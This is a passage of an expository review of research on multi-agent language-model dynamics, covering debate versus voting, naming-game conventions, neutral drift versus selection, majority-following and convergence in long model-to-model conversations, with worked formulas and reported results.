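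Deshpande and colleagues also studied two agents that are estimating a coin's bias and mistake each other's replies for fresh tosses. They still come to agree, but they become completely certain of a random value that has zero probability of equalling the correct average. Suppose one agent privately saw a head and the other a tail. Agents that understood each other would settle on an average of 1/2, and any sound estimate from two tosses would be very uncertain. The confused pair might become certain of 0.31 in one conversation and 0.78 in another. As in the Pólya urn, early replies shape later ones, but here the agents believe the resulting value is the coin's bias.

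### Debate or vote

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, often for several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models this as a process closely related to the Pólya urn. Agent i has a positive number α_k for each option k, like the counts in the urn. To answer, it draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those numbers as parameters, then draws an option using those probabilities. Averaged over the possible draws of probabilities, it picks option k with probability α_k divided by the sum of all its α's. For the correct option, this probability is the agent's belief, p_i. After each round, the agent adds one to α_k for each answer that chose option k, counting its own answer and those it read.

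Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that their belief in the right answer is 0.6. If c of their five answers are right, every agent's belief becomes (3 + c)/10. On average c is 3, so the expected belief is still 0.6. But because all five agents read the same answers, their beliefs move together in any one debate, and might all rise to 0.8 if every answer is right or fall to 0.4 if only one is.

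The general theorem has a symmetry condition: an agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads.

E[p_i,t | α_t−1] = p_i,t−1 if (1/|N(i)|) Σ_j p_j,t−1 = p_i,t−1

Here N(i) is the set of agents that agent i reads, t is the round, and the sum is over N(i). Identical agents that all read each other meet the condition, but an outlier does not. An agent with counts of 4 and 1 has a belief of 0.8. If it reads five answers from a group whose average belief is 0.6, its expected belief becomes (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. Any agent that starts away from the group will therefore move towards it on average, even when the direction of the group as a whole is unpredictable.

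If debate leaves the average belief unchanged, any improvement has to come from counting votes. Choi and colleagues prove a version of the Condorcet jury theorem that requires only that each agent be more likely to give the right answer than any other option, even if the probability of the right answer is below one half. Their main bound applies only when there are more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 0.2, the bound requires more than 100 agents, so they give a separate result for small groups.

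They then tested five agents on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent when every agent could read all the others.

| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | Vote after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

For Qwen, voting beat a short debate only because of arithmetic, where the plain vote scored 99 per cent and two rounds of debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2 per cent and two rounds of debate 73.4. Longer debates did worse even without arithmetic, averaging 71.1 per cent after five rounds. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, no form of debate beat voting on either of the two benchmarks tried. When the agents had different professional personas, debate beat voting on medical questions, by 84.2 to 82.4 per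 cent, but on school mathematics it scored at best 89.0 per cent, compared with 93.7 for voting.

To check the theorem more directly, Choi and colleagues tracked the five agents' mean accuracy from round to round and found it almost flat. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average pools many questions. If debate pulled agents towards whichever answer led at the start, accuracy would rise on questions where the majority began right and fall on those where it began wrong, and the average could still stay level.

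The arithmetic results also fit the theorem poorly. A single Qwen agent scored 81 per cent, while the vote after five rounds of debate scored 67. If debate only made the agents agree, the vote's score should have fallen from 99 towards 81, and probably not below it. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a voted score and the agents' mean accuracy are different measures.

### Giving debate a direction

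The neutral result depends on every answer counting equally. Choi and colleagues changed this by making agents keep the right answer once they had given it. On formal logic questions, this rule raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent. Real systems have no answer key, so the researchers also used the majority answer as a substitute. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in another they adopted the majority answer 30 per cent of the time. Both versions beat ordinary debate on average, but neither beat the plain vote.

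In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent also rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and the others give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round, which makes the belief a submartingale. In the example of five agents with a belief of 0.6, if each right answer counts as 1.2 and each wrong one as 0.7, the expected belief after one round is about 0.65.

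Language models are often overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to give more accurate confidence scores and to use other agents' scores. The trained agents' debates beat a plain vote by the original models in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 6.2 percentage points. Training alone could explain some of the gain, but the scores also seem to help. When both groups of agents started from diverse answers, those with confidence training beat those trained only to pick the best answer, again in 15 of 16 comparisons.

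The paper's other proposal is to draw ten candidate answers and start the debate with the five most diverse. This doesn't change how beliefs move afterwards, but it raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen, and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama.

Selecting for variety can lower accuracy when most of the candidates are right. If eight of the ten are right and the other two give different wrong answers, the selection must include both wrong ones, which leaves at most three right answers out of five. The proof that diversity helps does not allow for this, because it assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows. On the full MMLU benchmark, debate from diverse starts scored 74.3 per cent with Qwen and 68.7 per cent with Llama, while a plain vote scored 76.4 and 71.1 per cent.

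Agents can also judge the arguments they read instead of just counting them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this "private critique" to the model of Choi and colleagues. Under the same symmetry condition, the expected belief becomes

E[p_t] = p_t−1 + δ / (S + C)

where S is the agent's total count so far and C is the amount added in each round by the answers and the critique together. The advantage δ is the extra weight that the critique gives to the right answer, compared with a critique that merely repeated the agent's present belief. Suppose the critique adds 2 counts in the five-agent example. Repeating a belief of 0.6 would put 1.2 of them on the right answer. If the critique puts 1.6 there instead, δ is 0.4 and C is 7, so the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633. In the next round S is 12, and the same advantage adds only 0.021.

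While these gains shrink, the agents read increasingly similar contexts, so their answers become more correlated and the effective number of votes falls. Liu and colleagues use this tradeoff to explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

They also trained models to critique better. In training, a model solved a mathematics problem several times, read two of its own solutions and answered again, with rewards for correct answers at both stages. After ordinary training, five Qwen3-8B-Base agents averaged 54.2 per cent across four mathematics benchmarks by voting and 53.6 per cent after one round of debate. After self-debate training, they averaged 56.7 per cent by voting and 61.6 per cent after debate. This 4.9-point gain from debate over voting is hard to explain if agents only count answers.

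Another theory, published by Hu and colleagues in 2025, predicts that debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than the alternatives. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories describe different situations. In their system, a leader answers alone and consults other agents, one at a time, only when its output probabilities show that it is uncertain. They prove that this improves accuracy by at least P(uncertain) × ρ × δ, where ρ is here the chance that a consulted agent supplies a clearly correct answer and δ is the improvement that follows. If the leader is uncertain on 30 per cent of questions, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, accuracy rises by at least three percentage points. But the proof assumes that consultation does no harm when none of the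 consulted agents is right, even though the leader might then adopt another agent's mistake.

Confidence scores and critique push a debate in a particular direction by giving some answers more weight than others. The same mathematics applies if the extra weight goes to answers that are fluent or listed first. A group of agents would then move just as predictably towards those answers, whether or not they were right, through selection rather than neutral drift.

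### Do language models update this way?

Having a model read its own outputs is a clean test of the martingale property, because the outputs come from the model's own probabilities and it should not misjudge their source. Falck and colleagues showed models the results of 50 simulated coin tosses, had them generate more, and checked whether the models' predictions stayed the same on average, as a Bayesian's would. The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long out of date.

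Most models passed over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. When the data came from a bell curve instead of a coin, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test in ordinary language about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian. They call the failure "introspective hallucination" because a model's average prediction changes when it reads text that contains no new information.

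Small slips may explain why the longer runs went worse. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of departing from the pattern at each step, it has a 22 per cent chance of departing at least once within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Kang cites this study among the evidence that language models update in a Bayesian way, although the study concludes the opposite. His own proofs assume Bayesian updating.

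In a setup closer to normal use, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Each answer stayed in the context, and they recorded the exact probability the model gave each option. On a common-sense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The early shift violates the martingale property because it went in the same direction on average across separate runs.

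Kim and colleagues point out that the levelling off does not prove that the property holds from then on. If a model always returned to 0.5 after any rise or fall, its average over many runs would stay at 0.5, yet anyone who saw it at 0.7 could predict that it would fall.

Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the early shift. They either put a few "seed" answers in the context, drawn beforehand by asking the question in the ordinary way, or fine-tuned the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. They suggest that a series of past answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty, and that a short series gives too little.

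A model can settle on a wrong answer. On the common-sense benchmark, Llama was right 78 per cent of the time when asked directly. When it answered repeatedly without seeds, the option it favoured over the whole series was right only 50 per cent of the time. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78 per cent. The seeds therefore affected which answers the model favoured as well as how quickly it settled.

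Models read their own answers in both studies, so neither study measured how far a model moves when it reads another agent's answers, or whether it gives less weight to copies. If Llama's early shift also occurs with other agents' answers, several Llama agents taking turns in a shared thread would shift in the same direction over the first few messages. This would happen in most replicate worlds, even without a slanted source or copying.

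## Can models with no preference come to agree by chance?

Agents can settle on the same option even if none of them prefers it and nobody tells them to agree. Every agent in the last section's shared threads read every answer. In most of the experiments below, agents instead meet in pairs and remember only a few of their own meetings, so agreement has to spread from one meeting to the next.

Chance alone (neutral drift) or a slight bias that all the agents share (selection) can produce this agreement. Every agent ends up using the same word in both cases, so the agreement alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

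### The naming game

The standard experiment on this question is the naming game. The computer scientist Luc Steels published an early version in 1995. Players meet in random pairs, and each proposes a name for the same thing, trying to match the other. Afterwards, each remembers what both of them said. Groups of people who play this game end up with a shared name, although no player interacts with the whole group at once.

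In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game. A typical population had 24 agents running on the same model. Each agent had ten letters to choose from and a memory of five meetings. The prompt explained that a match earned points and a mismatch lost them. It didn't mention a wider group, and agents gained nothing from group-wide agreement.

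Most pairs failed to match at first. Then one letter became more common until every agent used it. This happened by about the fifteenth round with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later with Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

Different letters won in different runs, but some won much more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, "A" always won because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start. The pool of ten letters left out "A". Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference in their first choices from that pool, but their populations still favoured particular letters.

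A version with only two letters, M and Q, helps to explain this. In one set of tests, the agents' first choices were split almost evenly between the two. An agent that had matched its partner used the same letter again 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that had not matched switched letters 97.3 per cent of the time. The agents therefore treated the two letters alike in the first two meetings, but not in the third. After one history of two failed meetings, an agent chose M with probability 0.848, but when M and Q were swapped in that history, it chose Q with probability only 0.451. The two probabilities would have been equal if the agent had no preference between the letters.

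"No preference" in these experiments usually means only that the first choices were even. An agent's first choice shows how it responds only when its memory is empty, and the agent can still be biased in the contexts it meets later.

Once a population had agreed on a letter, it kept that letter indefinitely unless the researchers added agents that always used the other one. A large enough minority of these agents could make the rest switch, and the minority had to be larger when the established letter was one that populations tended to favour anyway.

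### How sampling alone breaks a tie

Tanaka's model, Quantized Simplex Gossip, has no points to win and no favoured label, so it isolates the effect of chance. There are N agents and K labels. Agent i's belief, x_i, is a list of K probabilities that add up to one. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker S sends a message y to a randomly chosen listener L, and the listener moves part of the way towards it:

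x_L′ = (1 − α)x_L + αy

The rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance the listener moves. It is unrelated to the counts α_k in the debate model.

Suppose there are 24 agents and three labels, with α = 0.2, and every agent starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If speakers could send their whole belief, each message would match what the listener already believed, so no belief would change. If the agents started with different beliefs, exchanging them in full would on average bring those beliefs closer together without favouring any label. Agents that exchange full probabilities therefore can't break a tie between labels.

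An agent in the naming game has to say one label. If the speaker says the first, the message is (1, 0, 0) and the listener's probabilities move from equal to about (0.467, 0.267, 0.267). The speaker had no reason to pick that label, yet the listener is now more likely to repeat it to another agent.

Tanaka uses the polarization, U = ‖x̄‖², to measure how far the group has moved. U is the sum of the squared entries of the average belief x̄. It ranges from 1/K, when the average belief is split equally among the K labels, to 1, when the whole group is certain of the same label. The single message above changes the average belief to about (0.3389, 0.3306, 0.3306) and raises U from 0.33333 to 0.33338. A message with either of the other labels would have raised U by the same amount. Chance determines which label the group moves towards, but any message sent from a perfect tie moves the group away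 from the centre.

The general result follows from the same steps. One meeting changes x̄ by (α/N)(y − x_L), so the change in U is

U′ − U = (2α/N) x̄·(y − x_L) + (α²/N²)‖y − x_L‖²

The term with x̄ averages to zero, because the message and the listener's belief both equal x̄ on average. That is the martingale property again. The squared term can't average to zero unless nobody moves. To see what it contains, write y − x_L as the sampling error, y − x_S, plus the difference between the two agents' beliefs, x_S − x_L. The sampling error averages to zero whatever the two agents believe, so the cross term disappears and the squares add:

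E[U′ − U | X] = (α²/N²) · (E‖x_S − x_L‖² + E[1 − ‖x_S‖²])

The term 1 − ‖x_S‖² is the variance of the message. A message that names one label has a squared length of 1, so E‖y − x_S‖² = 1 − 2‖x_S‖² + ‖x_S‖² = 1 − ‖x_S‖². When agents exchange full beliefs, only the other term remains, and it is zero if their beliefs are identical.

Sampling therefore adds α²/N² · (1 − ‖x_S‖²) to the expected polarization at each meeting. This increase is largest when the speaker is undecided and zero when the speaker is certain, so the group keeps moving until its members agree. For 24 agents, three labels and α = 0.2, the initial growth is 0.04/576 × 2/3, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per meeting, as in the worked example.

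If the agents' beliefs stay similar to each other, U approximately follows

U(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/K) · exp(−α²t/N²)

where t counts meetings. The characteristic time is N²/α², which is 14,400 meetings here, or 600 turns as listener for each agent. By then the average polarization has reached 0.75, and it takes about 27,300 meetings to reach 0.9. Doubling the group to 48 agents would quadruple both times.

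When α is 1, listeners copy outright and the process becomes the voter model, a standard model in probability theory. Consensus is certain, and each label's chance of winning equals its share of the average belief at the start, so three labels that start with equal shares each have a one-in-three chance. For smaller α, Tanaka's simulations usually produce a winner, but he doesn't prove that they always will.

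The rate α stays fixed, so a listener moves as far towards the message in its thousandth meeting as in its first, whereas later draws from a Pólya urn have less effect than early ones. A fixed rate is a reasonable approximation for agents with short memories, because old messages drop out and the remaining ones keep their weight. Agents that remembered and counted every message might stop changing while they still disagreed.

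A longer message weakens the effect if it reveals more of the speaker's belief. Suppose the speaker draws m labels independently and sends the whole list. The listener moves towards the average of the list, which has 1/m of the variance of a single label. Four labels per message cut the initial growth in the example to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and lengthen the characteristic time to 57,600 meetings. With ten labels, the time is 144,000 meetings. A long argument for a single label would not reduce the sampling noise, because it still contains only one draw from the speaker's belief.

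### When a small bias takes over

Real models are rarely perfectly neutral, so Tanaka also adds a small bias h to the choice between two labels. A speaker that believes in the favoured label with probability p now says it with probability

p̃ = p·e^h / (p·e^h + 1 − p)

With h = 0.01, an undecided speaker says the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time.

In each round of N meetings, the bias moves the group's average belief p̄ by an amount proportional to αh·p̄(1 − p̄). Sampling adds random scatter with a variance proportional to (α²/mN)·p̄(1 − p̄). The push from the bias is the same in a group of any size, whereas the scatter shrinks as the group grows. The outcome depends on the ratio of the two:

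Γ = mNh/α

If the labels start level, the favoured one wins with probability about 1/(1 + e^−Γ). The table gives the results for h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and one label per message. It also shows how often two groups with no contact between them would choose the same label.

| Agents in the group | Γ | Favoured label wins | Two separate groups agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 60% | 52% |
| 24 | 1.2 | 77% | 64% |
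| 100 | 5 | 99% | 99% |

The change from neutral drift to selection happens at around N = α/(mh), which is 20 agents here. More labels per message lower this number. With four per message, the favoured label would win 83 per cent of the time in a group of eight. Agents that move further at each meeting raise it, because a larger α increases the random scatter more than the push. If α were 1, the favoured label would win only 73 per cent of the time among 100 agents.

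A bias this small is very hard to find by testing one agent. It takes about 160,000 answers for the difference between 50.25 per cent and 50 per cent to reach two standard errors. A few runs with groups of 100 would make the bias obvious, but a hundred runs with groups of eight would barely reveal it, since the standard error on the 60 per cent would be five points.

Selection also moves separate replicate populations in the same direction, while neutral drift does not. Two companies that each ran 100 agents on the same model could end up with the same convention without any contact, because the same bias would influence both groups.

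Tanaka found this pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

### Tests on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

To test the neutral model, Tanaka had agents on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 choose one of three made-up five-letter labels for an object. The agents earned no points and remembered the last ten labels they had heard. Their prompts listed the labels in a new random order each time. Group sizes ranged from 2 to 32, with five runs of each size. To track the group's beliefs, Tanaka regularly asked every agent for a label and kept these answers out of the agents' memories.

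Three predictions held for both models. A single value of α, fitted to all group sizes at once, reproduced the average rise in polarization. Early growth in polarization fell roughly as 1/N², where N is the group size, and the number of meetings needed for consensus rose roughly as N². In a separate test, groups of four GPT-4o agents chose from ten labels and sent m labels per message, with m between one and four. Early growth fell roughly as 1/m.

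The early growth result is weaker support than it may seem, because many other updating rules would give the same pattern when the models start with no preference. Only one listener changes at each meeting, so the group average moves by about 1/N of the listener's step, and its squared movement is about 1/N² of the squared step.

The time to consensus is a better test, but the data are limited. Each run stopped after 30N meetings, and the averages include only runs that ended with a polarization above 0.9. For 32 agents, the formula predicts about 1,900 meetings even with α at its maximum of 1, but the runs stopped at 960. The formula overestimates the time when α is large, but the averages for the larger groups probably still omit some slow runs. The measured polarization is also too high in small groups, because it uses one answer per agent. Two undecided agents would score 0.67 on average,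 although their true polarization is 0.33.

The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. In many real systems, a coordinating agent speaks to all the others. Its random choices would reach everyone and would not average out as the group grew, so a large group of this kind might be as unpredictable as a small one. All the agents in each test ran on the same language model, so the tests don't show what happens when some agents are more easily swayed than others.

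The updating rule is a simplification too. It makes each label's influence fade gradually, whereas an agent with a memory of ten labels keeps each one in full until ten newer ones have arrived, then loses it. The Llama runs in *From Drift to Coherence* suggest that a model's first few answers can move it differently from later ones, which a constant α can't represent.

### Groups that overturn their members' preferences

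In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) returned to the version of the game with points and varied the group size from two agents to thousands. Because calling a model for every move would have cost too much, they recorded the probability that a model chose each of two words for all 1,365 memories an agent could have, then used those probabilities to simulate the game. In checks, the simulations agreed closely with games played by the models themselves.

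They used eleven pairs of words with known social associations and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. They ran each pair 1,000 times with 24 agents.

In some cases the group amplified a preference individual agents already had. In others, agents' first choices were evenly split, but their groups strongly favoured one word. In the remaining cases, groups settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. Llama agents with empty memories preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Groups of five or fewer did not show this reversal, so a test on a small group would have missed it.

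A reversal is possible because an agent chooses with an empty memory only once. Every later choice depends on how it responds to the other 1,364 possible memories, and those responses can favour a different name. The simple mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces amplification but neither of the other two patterns.

The outcomes also depended on the model. Groups running Phi-4 or QwQ-32B settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", even though each model on its own was almost equally likely to choose either word.

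Flint and colleagues counted an agent as neutral if its first choices were almost evenly split, which allows a probability of up to about 0.506 of picking one option. A preference that small can't explain the strong favourites in groups of 24, because chance alone shifts the split of 24 first choices by about ten percentage points. In groups of 10,000, chance shifts the split by only half a point, so an undetected preference could matter.

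Larger groups were more predictable in every case that reached agreement. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they agreed on "African" 59.9 per cent of the time in groups of three, 72.0 per cent in groups of ten, 98.1 per cent in groups of 100 and almost always in groups of 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents (Llama, with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B, with "Black" and "White").

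This broadly fits Tanaka's account of selection, but the measured win rate rose more slowly with group size than his formula predicts. In the formula, Γ grows in proportion to group size, so a win rate of 59.9 per cent with three agents would imply 79 per cent with ten and near certainty with 100.

The consensus times differ more sharply from the neutral model. Under neutral drift, the number of rounds should grow in proportion to group size, so 200 agents should need about eight times as many rounds as 24. Ashery and colleagues found that larger groups took a comparable number of rounds, and Flint and colleagues found that the typical number grew only with the logarithm of group size. The points probably explain the difference, because an agent that maximises its score picks the name it expects from its next partner, which is usually the one it has met most often. A name with a small lead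 then gains ground in most meetings instead of depending on chance.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation for the share x_k of agents that have memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_ij x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The equation is deterministic, so the starting mix determines the result. In most cases, agreement on the favoured word was stable. Agreement on the other word was either unstable, so that any small disturbance grew, or stable but could not be reached from the usual starting mix. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, and large groups kept using both.

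Unlike real agents, which write sentences, the agents in these games exchange single words. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave brief reasons for their choices. Neutral agents still formed biased groups, and the bias again grew with group size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version. In a statement from his university, City St George's in London, Baronchelli recommends testing a range of group sizes, because behaviour can change qualitatively between them.

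### The majority force

Researchers can measure a majority's influence directly by showing an agent the opinions of all the others. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless options, with half the group starting on each. At every step, one random agent read a list of all the others and their current opinions, then stated its own. The agents had no memory, no points to win and no instruction to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

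Let M be the group's lean, which is the number of agents on the first option minus the number on the second, divided by N. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(M) = ½[tanh(βM) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. They call β the majority force. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, M is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores this and chooses at random. With β = 1 it picks the first option about 60 per cent of the time, and with β = 3 about 77 per cent.

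An agent that copied a random member of this group would also pick the first option 60 per cent of the time. A majority force of 1 is therefore close to neutral copying when the group is nearly balanced. Above 1, agents follow the majority more than in proportion to its size, so a small lead tends to grow, whereas it tends to shrink if the force is below 1. Following the majority does not inherently favour either option, so chance still determines which one gets the early lead.

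The lean, M, settles where M = tanh(βM). If β is below 1, the only solution is zero and the group stays evenly divided. If β is 1.5, the lean settles at about 0.86 in one direction or the other, so about 93 per cent of agents agree.

Complete agreement takes a stronger pull, because a single dissenter is enough to spoil it. In a unanimous group, an agent picks the other option with probability ½(1 − tanh β), or approximately e^(−2β). A round of N choices then produces about N·e^(−2β) dissenters. This is less than one only if

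β > ½ ln N

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially with group size.

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the list of opinions grew longer, so each had a group size beyond which its agents were unlikely to agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group the researchers tried. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

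De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the natural limit of roughly 200 people that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed for informal human groups. The comparison is loose, since Dunbar's figure concerns lasting relationships, whereas the agents only chose between two letters. The estimates for large groups also rest on few runs. GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

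De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model they tested follows the same law, although the 2025 version of the preprint reports one exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities. The other nine models in that version were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Claude 2, three sizes of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the most recent came out in June 2024. The newest model in any of this section's experiments is Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody has shown that the size limits or fitted values hold for the models of 2026. More capable models tended to have a stronger majority force, so the limits may now be much higher.

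The formula also works only when the options have no meaning. The researchers used the letters "k" and "z", and swapped them at random to cancel any slight preference. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping couldn't remove the effect, and the formula no longer fitted. In real decisions the options usually mean something, so selection is likely to act alongside the majority force. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that two follow-up preprints suggest the tendency to follow the majority can lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

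Large groups found it harder to agree in these experiments, whereas nearly all the large groups in the naming game agreed. The difference is probably due to how much each agent reads. An agent in the naming game remembers five meetings, whatever the group's size. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a group of 1,000 has to respond to a list of 999 opinions, and most models follow the majority less closely when the list is long.

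## What happens when models talk to each other at length?

In open-ended conversations, researchers look at whether the agents' content, style and stated opinions become more alike as they talk, because these agents don't choose words or letters from a fixed list as those in the last section did.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Each debate opened with a neutral statement, and one agent had instructions to support a proposal while the other opposed it. The two agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed-play, mostly small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

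Self-play was the control because it shows where a model's debates end when its partner is a copy of itself. The copies still read each other's messages, so self-play is not an independent baseline. Comparing mixed-play with self-play measures the effect of changing the partner, but not the effect of having one.

### Where debates settle

Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a sentence embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that differences between topics would not hide differences between models. In self-play, all the models' replies started in roughly the same region, then moved apart over the debate until each model's replies occupied a separate region. Ko and Geiping compare these final regions to attractors, the states that a physical or mathematical system settles into from many starting points.

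They also scored how well separated the regions were. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own replies. It can't fall below 1, because the squared distance between two sets of replies already includes the spread of both. Two models with identical regions would score 2. The paper treats any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models scored above 1, but four of them scored below 2. The debates' movement apart over time is better evidence of separation.

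Two further checks support the finding. When both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", different models' conversations still ended in different regions, so the opposing roles did not create the pattern. Some of the debates were repeated with three random seeds and ended in similar regions each time, so the pattern was not due to chance in single runs. Both checks used only self-play, so they don't show whether different models would still influence each other without opposing roles.

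### Which model pulls harder

In mixed-play, models usually ended closer together than they did in self-play. For a given topic, let s_A and s_B be the final replies of models A and B in self-play, and m_A and m_B their final replies when they debate each other. Pair contraction is the share of the original gap that closes:

C = 1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖

Partnerward pull measures how far one model moves along the line towards its partner's self-play reply:

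α_A = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Suppose all the replies lie on a line, with s_A at 0 and s_B at 10. If A ends the joint debate at 2 and B ends it at 5, the gap shrinks from 10 to 3, a contraction of 70 per cent. A has moved 2 of the original 10 units towards B, a pull of 0.2, and B has moved 5 towards A, a pull of 0.5, so A influenced B more than B influenced A.

The average contraction was 23.6 per cent. The table shows some of the pairings.

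| Pair | Contraction | Stronger influence | Difference in pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Nemotron | 4.0% | Claude Haiku | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini | 32.2% | Claude Haiku | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash | 36.6% | Claude Haiku | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku and Qwen 3.5 | 26.9% | Claude Haiku | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Gemini Flash | 0.33 |

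Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.266, and influenced each of its five partners more than they influenced it. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.665, but its only partner in the published pairings was GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, so this is weak evidence that it is easily influenced in general.

If two models moved only along the line between them, their pulls would add up to the fraction of the gap that closed. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the pulls add up to 0.97, but the gap closed by only 68 per cent because the models also moved sideways, each by about 0.8 of the original gap on average. A debate between two models therefore does more than blend their separate habits.

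Partnerward pull can also be positive without any influence. A model's final reply varies from run to run. If its self-play reply happened to land unusually far from the partner's, its next reply would probably land nearer, whoever the partner was. With run-to-run variances σ_A² and σ_B², and a distance D between the models' average replies, the expected pull without influence is roughly

σ_A² / (D² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

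If both variances are 1 and D² is 2, this is 0.25, almost as large as Claude Haiku's measured pull. The same effect makes a model with consistent replies look more influential than one with variable replies. Running self-play a second time on every topic would show how much of the measured pull comes from this scatter.

Changes in style are easier to interpret. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 on eight traits, including flattery and "meta-commentary" (remarks about the conversation itself). In debates with copies of themselves, Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 for meta-commentary and the next highest model, Qwen 3.5, averaged 0.116. Other models made more of these remarks when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves, and the increase was larger than with any other partner. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite had the largest effect on their partners'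 flattery.

Similar effects on wording appear in larger groups. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) ran 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models proposed short labels for online comments. The overlap in their wording generally increased with more rounds. For five models given the most detailed instructions, it rose from 0.62 after one round to 0.72 after four, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The models were revising labels for the same comment, so the task itself called for some convergence.

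### Reaching agreement

Agents can sound more alike without agreeing. Ko and Geiping had each agent rate its own position from 1 to 5 after every turn. In mixed-play, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle of the scale, while Grok kept a strong position even as its replies came to resemble its partner's.

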